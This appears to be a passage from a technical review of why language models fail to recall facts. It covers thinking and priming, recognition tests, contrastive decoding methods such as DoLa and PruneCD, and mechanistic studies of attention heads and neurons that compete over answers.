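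The other mechanism is factual priming, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to reach. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong man with thinking switched off, but with thinking on it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. To test whether such facts help, Gekhman and colleagues extracted them from the model's thoughts, deleted any statement that gave the answer to the question, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking switched off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with filler of similar length, even when they deleted every fact that mentioned the answer at all.

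Priming can also mislead a model when the facts it generates are false. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 41.4% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions correctly when all the facts in its thoughts were true, but 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions account for part of this difference, since they produce more false facts and more wrong answers. A smaller difference remained between attempts at the same question.

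Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning effort left accuracy unchanged, which seems to conflict with these benefits. But they compared low effort with medium effort, while the other two studies compared thinking with no thinking. There may also be few related facts that could prime a model to recall basketball scores and lottery numbers.

### Does recognition show that the fact is stored?

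A model can find the right answer to a multiple-choice question by elimination. One WikiProfile question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the four options is Friends Again, which anyone can reject without knowing the answer.

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, measured how much this kind of inference contributes. They gave six models definitions and asked for the word. When a model had failed 21 times, they let it choose from four words. Among English words with a clear result, the models recognised about 11 for every one they did not. The researchers then replaced the right word with a wrong one that fitted the definition fairly well. The models chose this decoy 28% to 41% of the time, so inference explains a good part of their success. When the right word was among the options, they chose it 48 to 61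 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy.

A second test gave models the word's first letter instead of answer options. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times to a definition of "unilateralism". When given the first letter, *u*, it answered correctly in all 20 further attempts. It never did so without the letter or with a wrong one. Across the six models, the right first letter raised the success rate for English words by 50 percentage points compared with trying again without a letter, and a wrong letter lowered it.

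However, a model could use the first letter to search for any word that fits. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their controls can't distinguish this from retrieving a stored answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* comes closer to doing so, in a similar experiment with factual questions. Among answers with at least two tokens, supplying the first token of the right answer corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors made by 16 models. The researchers also supplied wrong first tokens that suited the type of answer and that the model had given the same probability as the right ones. The models continued the right beginnings more confidently than the wrong ones, which wouldn't be expected if they were using only the information in the cue. Yet they rarely produced the right beginning without the cue.

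The long passages in WikiProfile raise the same worry, because a passage of about 100 words can contain many clues to its ending. Calderon and colleagues used another model to filter out endings that were easy to guess. Their instructions give the example of an airline based in Johannesburg, where the missing words are "South Africa". The filter probably removed the most obvious cases, but a strong model can also guess less obvious ones, so 95% to 98% may overstate how much the best models have stored. A stricter check would use passages about events after a model's training, where every success must come from guessing or inference.

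Yes-or-no questions and two-way choices are even easier. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), small models that could produce almost none of the answers in some categories still scored at least 50% when choosing between the right answer and a random wrong one. Guessing also gives 50%, so the lowest of these scores are not evidence of knowledge. Davidson and colleagues' opposite phrasings control for a model's tendency to say yes, but not for lucky guesses.

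Even a recognition test without these flaws would not show whether recall draws on the same stored fact. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found that different parameters support the same fact in different tasks. If so, a model could learn to verify a fact without learning what it needs to produce it, and a better question would not help it recall the fact. This explanation fits the separate exposure thresholds for recognition and recall just as well as a shared stored fact does. It may also fit the benefits of thinking, because models often list candidate answers in their thoughts, and a model that can only recognise the right answer could pick it from that list.

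## What does contrastive decoding show about the cause?

A model that fails to recall a fact may fall back on an answer that is common in the training text. A weak model has learned which words are common but has learned fewer facts, so it should favor "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, as a strong model does, without having learned that the capital is Canberra. If the strong model has stored the right answer but gives a more common one a higher score, subtracting the weak model's scores from the strong model's should bring out the right answer.

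Contrastive decoding performs this subtraction. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, introduced it to make long texts less repetitive, not to explain factual errors. They call the strong model the expert and the weak one the amateur, and they score each possible next token by

score = log P_expert − log P_amateur

If the amateur is the same model without the question, this becomes a frequency correction.

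O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use a version with adjustable strength:

score = (1 + β)*s*ₑ − β*s*ₐ

Here *s*ₑ and *s*ₐ are the token's logits in the expert and the amateur. When β = 0, only the expert's logits determine the ranking. As β grows, the ranking approaches that of the original score.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model is completing "The capital of Australia is". Token A, "Sydney", has a probability of 0.5 in the expert and 0.6 in the amateur. Token B, "Canberra", has 0.3 and 0.05. We can use log-probabilities in place of logits, because this shifts every token's score by the same amount. With β = 0.5:

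- A: 1.5 × log 0.5 − 0.5 × log 0.6 = −0.78
- B: 1.5 × log 0.3 − 0.5 × log 0.05 = −0.31

Canberra wins, although the expert alone prefers Sydney. Any β above about 0.26 would be enough.

The same arithmetic can replace a right answer with a wrong one. If the question were about the capital of France, A could be "Paris" and B "Lyon". Because the fact is easy, the amateur also gives "Paris" a high probability, so the subtraction lowers that answer's score.

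### Why the score needs a cut-off

Now add a token C, with a probability of 0.001 in the expert and 0.000001 in the amateur:

| Token | Expert | Amateur | Original score | Score with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.18 | −0.78 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.79 | −0.31 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | −3.45 |

C gets the highest original score, even though its probability is very low under both models, because its probability under the expert is 1,000 times that under the amateur. In a real case from Li and colleagues, the nonsensical continuation "NetMessage" scored highest even though its probability under the expert was only three in a billion.

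Their remedy is to consider only tokens that satisfy

P_expert(token) ≥ α × (highest P_expert of any token)

With α = 0.1, the cut-off in the example is 0.05, which removes C and keeps B. The cut-off also helps when both models are confident in the same token. After "unic", both give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score is close to zero, but it is still chosen because no other token passes the cut-off. Without the cut-off, the similarity of the output to human text fell from 0.92 to 0.01 on a scale where 1 is best.

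O'Brien and Lewis's version rejects C even without a cut-off, at least when β is 0.5, but they kept the cut-off anyway.

### Gains in reasoning, losses in recall

On news, Wikipedia articles and stories, human raters preferred contrastive decoding to top-*p* sampling for coherence 2.6 times as often as the reverse. In a control experiment, Li and colleagues used a trigram model as the amateur. A trigram model predicts each word from the two before it, so it captures little except which words commonly follow each other. The resulting texts scored 0.73 for similarity to human text, compared with 0.91 to 0.94 with small neural amateurs. The researchers attribute the lower score to the trigram model's mistakes being too unlike the expert's. Removing simple word frequencies therefore does not explain why contrastive decoding improved the texts.

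O'Brien and Lewis tested questions with right answers, using LLaMA-65B as the expert and a model with 1.5 billion parameters as the amateur:

| Task | Without contrast (%) | With contrast, β = 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 51.0 | 56.8 |
| HellaSwag (sensible continuations) | 84.2 | 87.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 56.1 | 59.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 63.5 | 63.4 |
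| CommonsenseQA | 77.5 | 77.1 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 60.0 | 57.8 |
| TriviaQA | 72.2 | 69.9 |

The loss on TriviaQA is hard to reconcile with the frequency explanation, because common wrong answers should hide stored facts most often on short factual questions. Marking errors don't explain the loss. The researchers found that about half of the answers marked wrong were actually right, but after a rough correction the score was still lower with contrast (83.7%) than without it (85.8%). One possible reason is that the amateur model knows many popular facts, as in the Paris example.

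The gain on GSM8K seems to come from better reasoning. It disappeared when the prompt contained no worked reasoning, and contrastive decoding slightly lowered accuracy on standalone arithmetic. The model also copied less of the question into its reasoning.

The choice of amateur also mattered. A fully trained 7-billion-parameter amateur lowered the GSM8K score to 49.9%, but a checkpoint of the same model from a tenth of the way through training raised it to 57.0%. A partly trained model is a promising amateur for testing the frequency explanation because it has had less chance to learn rare facts. O'Brien and Lewis reported this comparison only for mathematics.

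Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested both formulas in *Speculative Contrastive Decoding*, using Llama 2 models of 70 and 7 billion parameters. Each formula raised accuracy on GSM8K by less than one point. On the programming problems of HumanEval, the original formula raised accuracy from 28.7% to 37.2%, and the later one raised it to 33.5%.

### Contrasting a model with its own earlier layers

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) replaces the amateur model with an earlier layer of the same model. It converts that layer's hidden state into token scores, as Huang and colleagues later did in their test on confident errors. When a model names the capital of Washington state, "Seattle" may be probable at every layer, while "Olympia" becomes more probable only in the later ones. Subtracting the earlier layer's scores from the final layer's should then favour "Olympia".

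For each new token, DoLa picks the candidate layer whose probabilities differ most from those of the last layer. If *q* is the last layer's distribution, *r* the earlier layer's and *m* their average, the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ *q* log(*q*/*m*) + ½ Σ *r* log(*r*/*m*)

The sums run over the vocabulary, and the result is zero if the two distributions are identical. The candidates come from one range of layers, such as the lower or upper half. The researchers choose the range by testing each one on separate questions.

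They tried the method on four LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters:

| Task | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, written answers | +12.2 to +17.4 |
| TruthfulQA, ranking the best answer first | −1.2 to +6.6 |
| FACTOR (choosing the factual continuation of a text) | +0.2 to +3.7 |
| StrategyQA (questions that combine several facts) | +1.0 to +4.0 |
| GSM8K | −0.3 to +2.8 |

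The large gain on written answers partly reflects fewer refusals. The score requires an answer to be both truthful and informative, and "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative. LLaMA-33B gave this reply to 38.1% of the questions without DoLa and 8.2% with it. The share of all answers that were truthful fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. Among answers that weren't refusals, the truthful share rose from about 39% to 53%, so DoLa may have made those answers more truthful, although the two shares cover different sets of questions.

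Some of the multiple-choice gains depend on how the answers are scored. MC2 is the share of probability on the true options. DoLa raised it from 40.6 to 63.8 for LLaMA-7B, but only to 52.2 when softmax was used to convert the contrasted scores back into probabilities. Half of the gain therefore came from skipping that step. Softmax made little difference to MC1, the share of questions on which the best answer ranks above every false one (32.2 without softmax and 31.9 with it).

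Another of their tests raises more doubt about the frequency explanation. They subtracted the predictions of layer 0, the word embeddings, and LLaMA-7B's MC1 score rose from 25.6 to 31.6, nearly as much as with the full method. At layer 0, no information has yet moved between tokens, so the prediction depends only on the latest token. It can't contain a habit of linking Sydney with Australia if "Australia" came earlier in the text. Most of the gain on this test must therefore have another source.

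The choice of layer does matter, however. On FACTOR, subtracting randomly chosen layers lowered the scores of the three larger models, in one case by almost eight points.

### Are early layers good amateurs?

An early layer can serve as an amateur only if it makes meaningful predictions. In *PruneCD*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,000 trivia questions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The early-layer predictions that DoLa used had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the full model. The maximum for this model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is 11.76, so the early layers spread probability almost evenly across all tokens. On average, only 0.43 of their 25 most probable tokens were also in the full model's top 25.

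Subtracting a flat distribution cannot remove a preference for common answers. In the original score, the subtraction lowers every token by the same amount, so their order stays the same. In O'Brien and Lewis's version, it leaves (1 + β)*s*ₑ, equivalent to lowering the temperature to 1/(1 + β), or 0.67 when β is 0.5. Greedy decoding would still give the same answer, but sampled answers would be less random. The ranking of whole answers could also change, as in the tea example, where a low temperature put New York ahead of Boston.

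Yu and colleagues' result doesn't show that all of DoLa's contrasts were flat, because they measured a newer model than those in the DoLa paper, and the DoLa paper used higher layers for TruthfulQA.

Skipping eight layers in the middle of the model, instead of stopping early, gave more informative predictions. Their average entropy was 2.27, and they shared 15.5 of their top 25 tokens with the full model's. PruneCD therefore builds its amateur by skipping layers, and it picks the ones whose removal most damages the model's TruthfulQA score. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were:

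| Task | Greedy | DoLa | PruneCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 37.3 | 52.6 | 79.0 |
| TriviaQA | 67.0 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Natural Questions (factual web searches) | 37.0 | 37.3 | 37.6 |
| GSM8K | 77.2 | 78.2 | 81.4 |

Most of the increase on TruthfulQA came from more informative answers. Truthfulness rose only from 88.9% to 92.8%, while informativeness rose from 42.0% to 85.2%. On ordinary factual questions, contrastive decoding raised accuracy by about half a point even with the better amateur model. If common answers were keeping the model from giving many of the facts it had stored, we would expect a larger gain.

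An answer that appears in the later layers can be wrong too. Sun, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models*, applied DoLa to FLAN-T5 models. In one case, a word required by the instructions rose from rank 3,992 in a middle layer to fifth in the last, and the contrast put it first. In another, the later layers gave more weight to a natural-sounding blog post, so DoLa left out the ending that the user had demanded. Overall, the method helped the smallest model, hurt two of the three larger ones and had little effect on the third.

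### Other ways to choose the amateur

*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) kept DoLa's subtraction but used attention to choose which layer to subtract. One rule picks the layer whose attention differs most from the last layer's, another picks the layer with the most widely spread attention, and a third picks the layer with the most concentrated attention. For LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, picking the layer with the most concentrated attention raised MC3, the share of true options that rank above every false one, to 36.5, compared with 30.5 for DoLa and 20.6 for the unmodified model.

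For Mistral-7B, the rule for choosing a layer made almost no difference. Choosing the layer with the most spread or the most concentrated attention gave identical scores on all three measures, and DoLa's own rule differed by 0.1 points on one of them. The reason may be that the candidate layers all made similarly uninformative predictions, but the researchers did not test this.

For LLaMA-33B, DoLa ranked the best answer first on 261 of 817 questions, and the rule for widely spread attention did so on 237. Only 150 questions were in both groups. If contrast simply uncovered facts the model had stored, we might expect more overlap.

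Researchers can also train an amateur to make mistakes. One method, induce-then-contrast decoding, fine-tunes a model on false answers and subtracts its predictions from those of a normal model. The later *DHI* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a model learns only the kinds of error in its training data. *DHI* instead trains the amateur on correct answers but gives less weight to the tokens that state the fact, aiming for fluent answers with many different errors.

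Their method averaged 53.2 across three multiple-choice measures on TruthfulQA. Greedy decoding with Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 40.1, DoLa 41.1, and a 70-billion-parameter expert contrasted with a 7-billion-parameter amateur 42.2. DoLa and the expert-amateur pair both increased MC2, but they ranked the best answer first less often than the same models did without contrast (33.0% against 37.6% for DoLa, and 33.7% against 37.7% for the 70-billion-parameter expert).

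The better result for a trained amateur doesn't show that the original model already had the correct answers internally but failed to output them. Like a probe, the amateur learns from thousands of human-labelled examples, and subtracting its scores can pass on some of what it learned. For instance, the subtraction could penalize the style of typical wrong answers.

### Which controls separate the explanations?

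A gain from contrastive decoding is consistent with the frequency explanation, but a sharper distribution, less repetition or fewer refusals could also produce it. The most thorough controls come from work on models that describe images, where researchers contrast a model's normal predictions with its predictions for a blurred image or a misleading prompt. For questions about whether an object is in a picture, *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) attributes the improvements to a general shift towards answering "Yes" and to the cut-off, which made sampling behave like greedy decoding. Methods unrelated to whether the answers were true did about as well.

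In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that probes could detect whether an object was in the picture from the model's eighth layer onwards, but the contrast hardly used this information. They tested whether it pushed wrong "Yes" answers away from "Yes" more than right ones. For three methods, the AUROC was 0.52, 0.64 and 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. The method with the highest figure made "Yes" more likely on average even when the object was absent. When the researchers replaced the contrast with random noise of similar size, the captions contained no more invented objects than with the contrast, and sometimes fewer.

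For text, the evidence on each alternative is less complete. A sharper distribution cannot explain the GSM8K gains in O'Brien and Lewis's main test, because they used greedy decoding with and without contrast, and sharpening never changes the most probable token. When they chose answers by a vote over many samples, the full method helped but the cut-off alone did not.

On TruthfulQA, sharpening did at least as well as contrast. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) compared several methods with greedy decoding on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Sampling at a temperature of 0.3 gained two points, contrastive decoding lost two, and the best of seven DoLa settings lost one. These tests used only 100 or 200 questions, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The results are consistent with those of Huang and colleagues, whose 24 layer-contrast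 settings gave no meaningful net gain on confident errors.

Less repetition plausibly explains the better long texts and perhaps part of the gain in mathematics, where the model copied less from the question. It is unlikely to explain DoLa's gains. Chuang and colleagues found that DoLa sometimes increased repetition, so they added a repetition penalty. The same penalty made ordinary decoding worse on both reasoning tasks.

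A direct test of the frequency explanation would sort questions by how often each answer appears with the subject in the training text, as Kang and Choi did with the Pile. If the explanation is right, contrastive decoding should help mainly where a wrong answer is more common than the right one, and help little or even hurt where the right answer is more common. None of these studies reports this comparison. It would also help to know whether contrastive decoding mostly corrects questions on which a probe already ranks the right answer first. If it corrects other questions just as often, the gains are weak evidence that it brings out knowledge the model already has.

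## Do separate circuits compete to decide the answer?

Contrastive decoding works with the scores a model gives to tokens, so it cannot show which parts of the model produced a wrong answer. To find out, researchers look inside models for circuits (groups of components that work together) and test whether some push towards the right answer while others push towards a wrong one.

### How a right answer can be outvoted

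Each layer has several attention heads, which work separately, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Every head and MLP adds a vector to the hidden state, so the final hidden state is a sum. *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) counts 1,057 terms in this sum for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2: the vector for the latest token and one vector from each of the 1,024 heads and 32 MLPs.

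To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in the final hidden state by the matching number in a vector for that token, and adds the results. This operation, the dot product, can be applied to each term separately:

*z*ₜ = **u**ₜ · (**r**₀ + **r**₁ + … + **r**ₙ) = **u**ₜ·**r**₀ + **u**ₜ·**r**₁ + … + **u**ₜ·**r**ₙ

Here **u**ₜ is the vector for token *t*, and **r**₀ to **r**ₙ are the vectors that the components add. The model rescales the sum before computing the scores, but this multiplies every term by the same factor. Each component therefore raises or lowers the score of every token.

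In the Canberra example, the logit was 5.0 for "Sydney" and 4.4 for "Can". With made-up numbers, these scores could break down like this:

| Component | Sydney | Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Head that raises names often seen with "Australia" | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Head that retrieves capitals | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Late MLP | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Total | 5.0 | 4.4 |

The head that retrieves capitals pushes the output toward Canberra by 1.8, but the other components together push it toward Sydney by 2.4, so Sydney is more probable even though the model has retrieved the right answer.

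Researchers use three main tools to study such contests. One is the logit lens, which converts an earlier layer's hidden state into token scores, as DoLa also does. Applying it to a single head's output gives that head's row in the table. The logit lens is least reliable in the early layers.

Ablation removes a component by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts. Without the head that raises names seen with "Australia", Canberra would win by 3.5 to 2.6. Activation patching runs the model on two prompts and copies a component's output from one run into the other. If the answer changes, that output carried information that affects the choice. Both methods can also change what later components do, so a component's full effect may differ from the effect shown in the table.

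### Recalling a fact or copying from the prompt

It is easiest to set up a contest between a fact the model has learned and a false statement in the prompt. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) combined countries with other countries' capitals to make 62,992 prompts. For example, they told models that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. A model could recall Warsaw or copy London.

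Pythia-1.4B, an open model trained on the Pile, gave the true capital 43% of the time and the false one 26%. It recalled the true capital more often for countries that appeared often in the Pile. It was less likely to copy a false capital with a common name, such as Beijing, than one with a rare name, such as Palikir. A preference for common words would have made it more likely to copy the common names. Larger models recalled more true capitals, starting with those of the most frequently mentioned countries.

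The researchers then used the logit lens on individual heads and found one in layer 15 that consistently favoured the true capital. Multiplying its output by −0.7 raised the share of copied answers to 86% and cut the share of true ones to 4%. A negative factor reverses the head's contribution, so this is a stronger intervention than removing it. Strengthening the head had much less effect, raising the share of true answers from 43% to 50%.

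The head dealt with geography rather than truth. The tokens it promoted most strongly were largely place names and related words. When Yu and colleagues applied the same change to CounterFact, a dataset that covers many kinds of fact, the model gave fewer true answers, fewer copied answers, and more answers that were neither.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used the CounterFact dataset. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They chose 10,000 facts that GPT-2 small completed correctly without the false statement. With the false statement included, the model scored the false answer above the true one in 96% of cases. This is not an error rate, because the instruction to redefine makes the false answer a reasonable completion.

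According to the logit lens, the scores of both the true and the false answer rose through the layers to around 15, and the false answer scored higher after the fifth layer. Attention heads contributed more to this difference than MLPs did.

Two attention heads in the last layers accounted for about 70% of the total push in favour of the true answer. They attended mainly to the false answer in the prompt and lowered its score, rather than raising the true answer's. Removing both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.1% to 0.7%, while multiplying their attention to the false answer by 5 raised the share to about 50%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised that model's share of true answers from 30% to about 50%.

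### Do the "factual" heads respond to truth?

A head that lowers the score of a false answer might do so because the answer is false or because it is in the prompt. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested this by replacing the false statements with true ones, so that strengthening the heads should do no harm if they suppress only falsehoods. The heads seem to suppress copying in general, because multiplying their attention by 10 made GPT-2 give the true answer less than 70% of the time, even though the prompt had just stated it. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70%, and its other replies mostly began with "the" or "also".

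Some of the facts that GPT-2 appeared to recall were also in the prompt. In 62% of its prompts, the subject contained the answer, as "Apple A5" does when the question is who developed it. With the heads' attention multiplied by 10, GPT-2 answered 71% of these prompts correctly. It answered only 23% of the others correctly, and in 45% of them it gave neither the true answer nor the false one. Suppressing one word may often have led the model to copy another. Pythia-6.9B did better on prompts without such hints. Strengthening its heads raised the share of true answers from about 30% to 40%.

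Campregher and colleagues reproduced the main result, and it held for other sentence structures. The effect also depended on the kind of answer. One head in layer 24 of Pythia-6.9B favoured the false answer when the answer was a location and the true one when it was a language. Its average effect was close to zero, so a search for heads with a large average effect would miss it.

Suppression can also cause a mistake when the prompt contains no false statement. Wang and colleagues told Llama 2 chat models to answer truthfully without using a certain word. Forbidding the right answer cut its odds more than a thousandfold compared with forbidding a wrong one. The researchers then measured how much each component contributed to this drop:

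importance of component *i* = average of [LO(**R** − **r**ᵢ + **r**ᵢ′) − LO(**R**)]

**R** is the sum of all the components' outputs when a wrong answer is forbidden, and **r**ᵢ is component *i*'s contribution to that sum. The patch replaces **r**ᵢ with **r**ᵢ′, the same component's output when the right answer is forbidden. LO gives the log-odds of the right answer, so the most important components have the most negative values. Patching the top 35 components (28 heads and seven MLPs) out of 1,057 was enough to reproduce the full effect.

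These components did not follow a single rule, and some responded to words that nobody had forbidden. When the researchers forbade the irrelevant word "floor", the 7-billion-parameter model gave "California" a probability of 96.3% as the state where the Golden Gate Bridge is. When they also described the assistant as being "from California", the probability fell to 17.7%, reducing the odds by a factor of about 120, and the wrong answer "San Francisco" became the most likely. Replacing a single attention head's output with its output from a run without this effect made "California" the top answer again, at 37.3%.

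This is a clear case of a right answer losing because other components pushed against it. But Wang and colleagues designed the prompt after finding a head that often attended to "California", so the example doesn't show how often such mistakes happen on ordinary prompts.

### Is copying easier to cause than recall?

Strengthening the head in Yu and colleagues' study had less effect than reversing it, which suggests that it is harder to make a model recall a fact than to make it copy. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, tested this on three models with one or two billion parameters. They wrote two sentences containing a false answer to each question. One stated it as the answer, and the other mentioned it in an unrelated context. They subtracted the average hidden state for the first kind of sentence from the average for the second, which gave a vector **v**.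 They then changed the hidden states at chosen layers and tokens:

new hidden state = old hidden state + α**v**

A positive α should make the model ignore the false answer, and a negative α should make the model copy it. Recall worked best at α = 30, while α = −3 was enough for copying. The researchers could trigger copying by changing the hidden states at the subject, the false answer or the last token of the prompt, and the text stayed fluent. They could restore recall only by changing the hidden states at the false answer, which made the output markedly less fluent. This change reduced attention to the false answer in later layers and increased attention to the subject.

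Although copying was "easier", it did not succeed more often than recall. On one set of questions, the best layer for recall led Gemma 2 2B to give the true answer 66% of the time, while the best layer for copying led it to give the false one 34% of the time. For the smallest model, the rates were 25% and 15%.

The two directions also started from different prompts. To test recall, Farahani and colleagues stated the false answer as an established fact, which gave the model a strong cue to copy it. To test copying, they only mentioned it vaguely. The values of α are hard to compare because the best layers differed and **v** may be longer in some layers than in others. Farahani and colleagues also instructed the models to copy the answer from the context whenever it was there, so the difference may partly reflect those instructions rather than a general property of recall.

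### When later layers overturn a right answer

If copying heads act late, the logit lens might show the right answer in the middle layers and a wrong one in later layers. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found this pattern in 11 models classifying texts, for example as positive or negative. The prompts contained worked examples whose labels were either correct or consistently swapped. In GPT-J, accuracy was similar for both kinds of prompt up to about layer 13, then fell when the labels were swapped.

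The researchers then removed parts of the model after layer 16. These are GPT-J's average accuracies on 14 datasets:

| Version of GPT-J | Wrong labels in prompt (%) | Correct labels in prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 37.4 | 65.5 |
| Without late layers | 47.7 | 64.0 |
| Without late attention heads | 47.6 | 64.5 |
| Without late MLPs | 38.0 | 65.8 |

Removing only the heads helped as much as removing whole layers, so the heads caused most of the damage. Halawi and colleagues used only a toy task about plants, sports and animals to find five heads that attend to earlier examples of the same class and copy their labels. On that task, these heads raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the right label's. Removing them closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between wrong and correct labels on the 14 real datasets, while removing five random heads barely helped. *Function Induction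 and Task Generalization* (2025) later identified two more groups of heads that help models process false examples.

The model may have learned from the examples that "positive" now meant "negative", rather than overturning a right answer. To test this, Halawi and colleagues replaced the labels on one dataset with "A" and "B", which have no usual meaning in the task. The middle layers then did no better than guessing. They had apparently been relying on the labels' ordinary meanings, and the later layers switched to the meanings in the prompt.

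The evidence is weaker for prompts with correct labels, which are closer to ordinary use. The researchers report that stopping early still helped on most datasets with these prompts. But as the table shows, removing GPT-J's late layers lowered its average accuracy from 65.5% to 64.0%. A similar removal in the larger GPT-NeoX raised average accuracy from 61.7% to 62.2%, a difference smaller than the standard error.

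Wrong answers can also form as early as right ones. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) examined clips that a model interpreted correctly from the audio but incorrectly from its own written caption alone. The wrong idea typically appeared at about the depth where right answers usually emerge, and later layers did not revise it. But these errors arose because the captions had left out the decisive detail, so there was no right answer for later layers to overturn.

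### Neurons that respond to word frequency

Some components affect the choice of answer without responding to its content. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons (individual units of an MLP) in the last layer of Pythia-410M that raise or lower every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of that token's frequency in the training text. When this model's next-token predictions are uncertain, they move closer to the overall frequencies of tokens.

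Of these neurons, the one that the researchers examined most closely would tend to reduce a model's preference for "Sydney" over a rarer name. When it is more active, it lowers the scores of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This brings the predictions closer to the true frequencies by partly correcting the model's tendency to predict common tokens even more often than they occur. That tendency must come from elsewhere in the model.

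Stolfo and colleagues also studied entropy neurons, which make a model less confident by shrinking the differences between all the logits, much as a higher temperature does. This hardly affects which token ranks first. The researchers tested both kinds of neuron on general text, so the neurons' effect on factual errors is unknown.

### The choice between answering and declining

A model may also give a wrong answer because its tendency to say "I don't know" has been suppressed. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a circuit of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. As the forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* summarizes it, the model declines to answer by default, and signals that mark a person or thing as known suppress this refusal. Anthropic hypothesizes that many invented answers arise when these signals suppress the refusal by mistake,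 for example when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact the user wants.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2025) found similar signals in Gemma 2 2B using sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into many directions that are easier to interpret. Some directions were active for names the model could recall facts about, and others for names it could not. Changing these signals could make a model refuse questions about familiar names or invent details about unfamiliar ones.

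A model can recognise a name without knowing the right answer. In the forum post's tests, Gemma confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic, and changing the recognition signal still affected its behaviour. The recognition circuit could explain why a model answers when it should decline, and a validator might then reject the answer, but the circuit is not evidence that the model had stored the right one.

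### How often does competition cause errors on plain questions?

Most of these experiments put a falsehood in the prompt, often next to a fact that the model would otherwise have got right. They show that a model can give a competing answer instead of the correct one, but they don't show how often this happens when the prompt contains only a question.

Copying heads are unlikely to explain many ordinary errors. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) compared five pairs of models with similar sizes and training data, each consisting of a Pythia model, which uses attention, and a Mamba model, which does not. The Mamba models were less likely to adopt misleading information from the prompt, but they failed just as often at recalling facts without any context. In separate tests on obscure facts, three instruction-tuned models rarely knew the right answer.

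*On the Tip of the Tongue* provides the most direct measurement. It tested eight models with one to eight billion parameters on 500 plain factual questions each. A model failed a question if the right answer's first token did not have the highest final score among tokens with letters or digits. The researchers then checked whether the right token could be read from the middle layers, counting it as readable only if it outscored a set of up to eight other answers of the same type, such as other cities. This test is stricter than that of Tao and colleagues, who counted any right answer among the top 100 tokens.

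The logit lens found the right answer in 23% to 42% of failures, depending on the model, and a trained probe found it in 27% to 31%. Some of these finds must be luck, since a random guess among nine answers is right 11% of the time. A control probe trained on random labels found the right answer in 10% to 15% of failures. The real probe's rate was 14 to 21 percentage points higher, so a minority of failures seem to contain a detectable right answer that another answer outranks by the last layer. All three reading methods agreed on 10% to 16% of failures.

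The study also tested whether these answers failed to rank first because their own support was too weak or the rival's was too strong. Raising the right token's support to the level typical of the model's correct answers put it first in 83% to 92% of failures. Lowering the rival's support to its typical level in correct answers put the right token first in only 3% to 8%. Weak support therefore seems to be the more common problem, although lowering one rival's support may let another wrong answer rank first.

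The first result does not show that the model knew the answer, because the researchers had to specify which token to raise. Among failures in which the right token was about equally far behind, raising its support succeeded 7 to 16 points less often when the right answer was readable in the middle layers than when it was not.

Word frequency had a real but small effect. In 67% to 82% of failures, the model's average final hidden state already favoured the wrong token, although this was more likely because the wrong token was chosen for comparison on the basis that it had won. The average also tended to favour common tokens. But removing the direction associated with frequency corrected only 2% to 5% of failures, compared with 0.5% to 2% for a random change of the same size.

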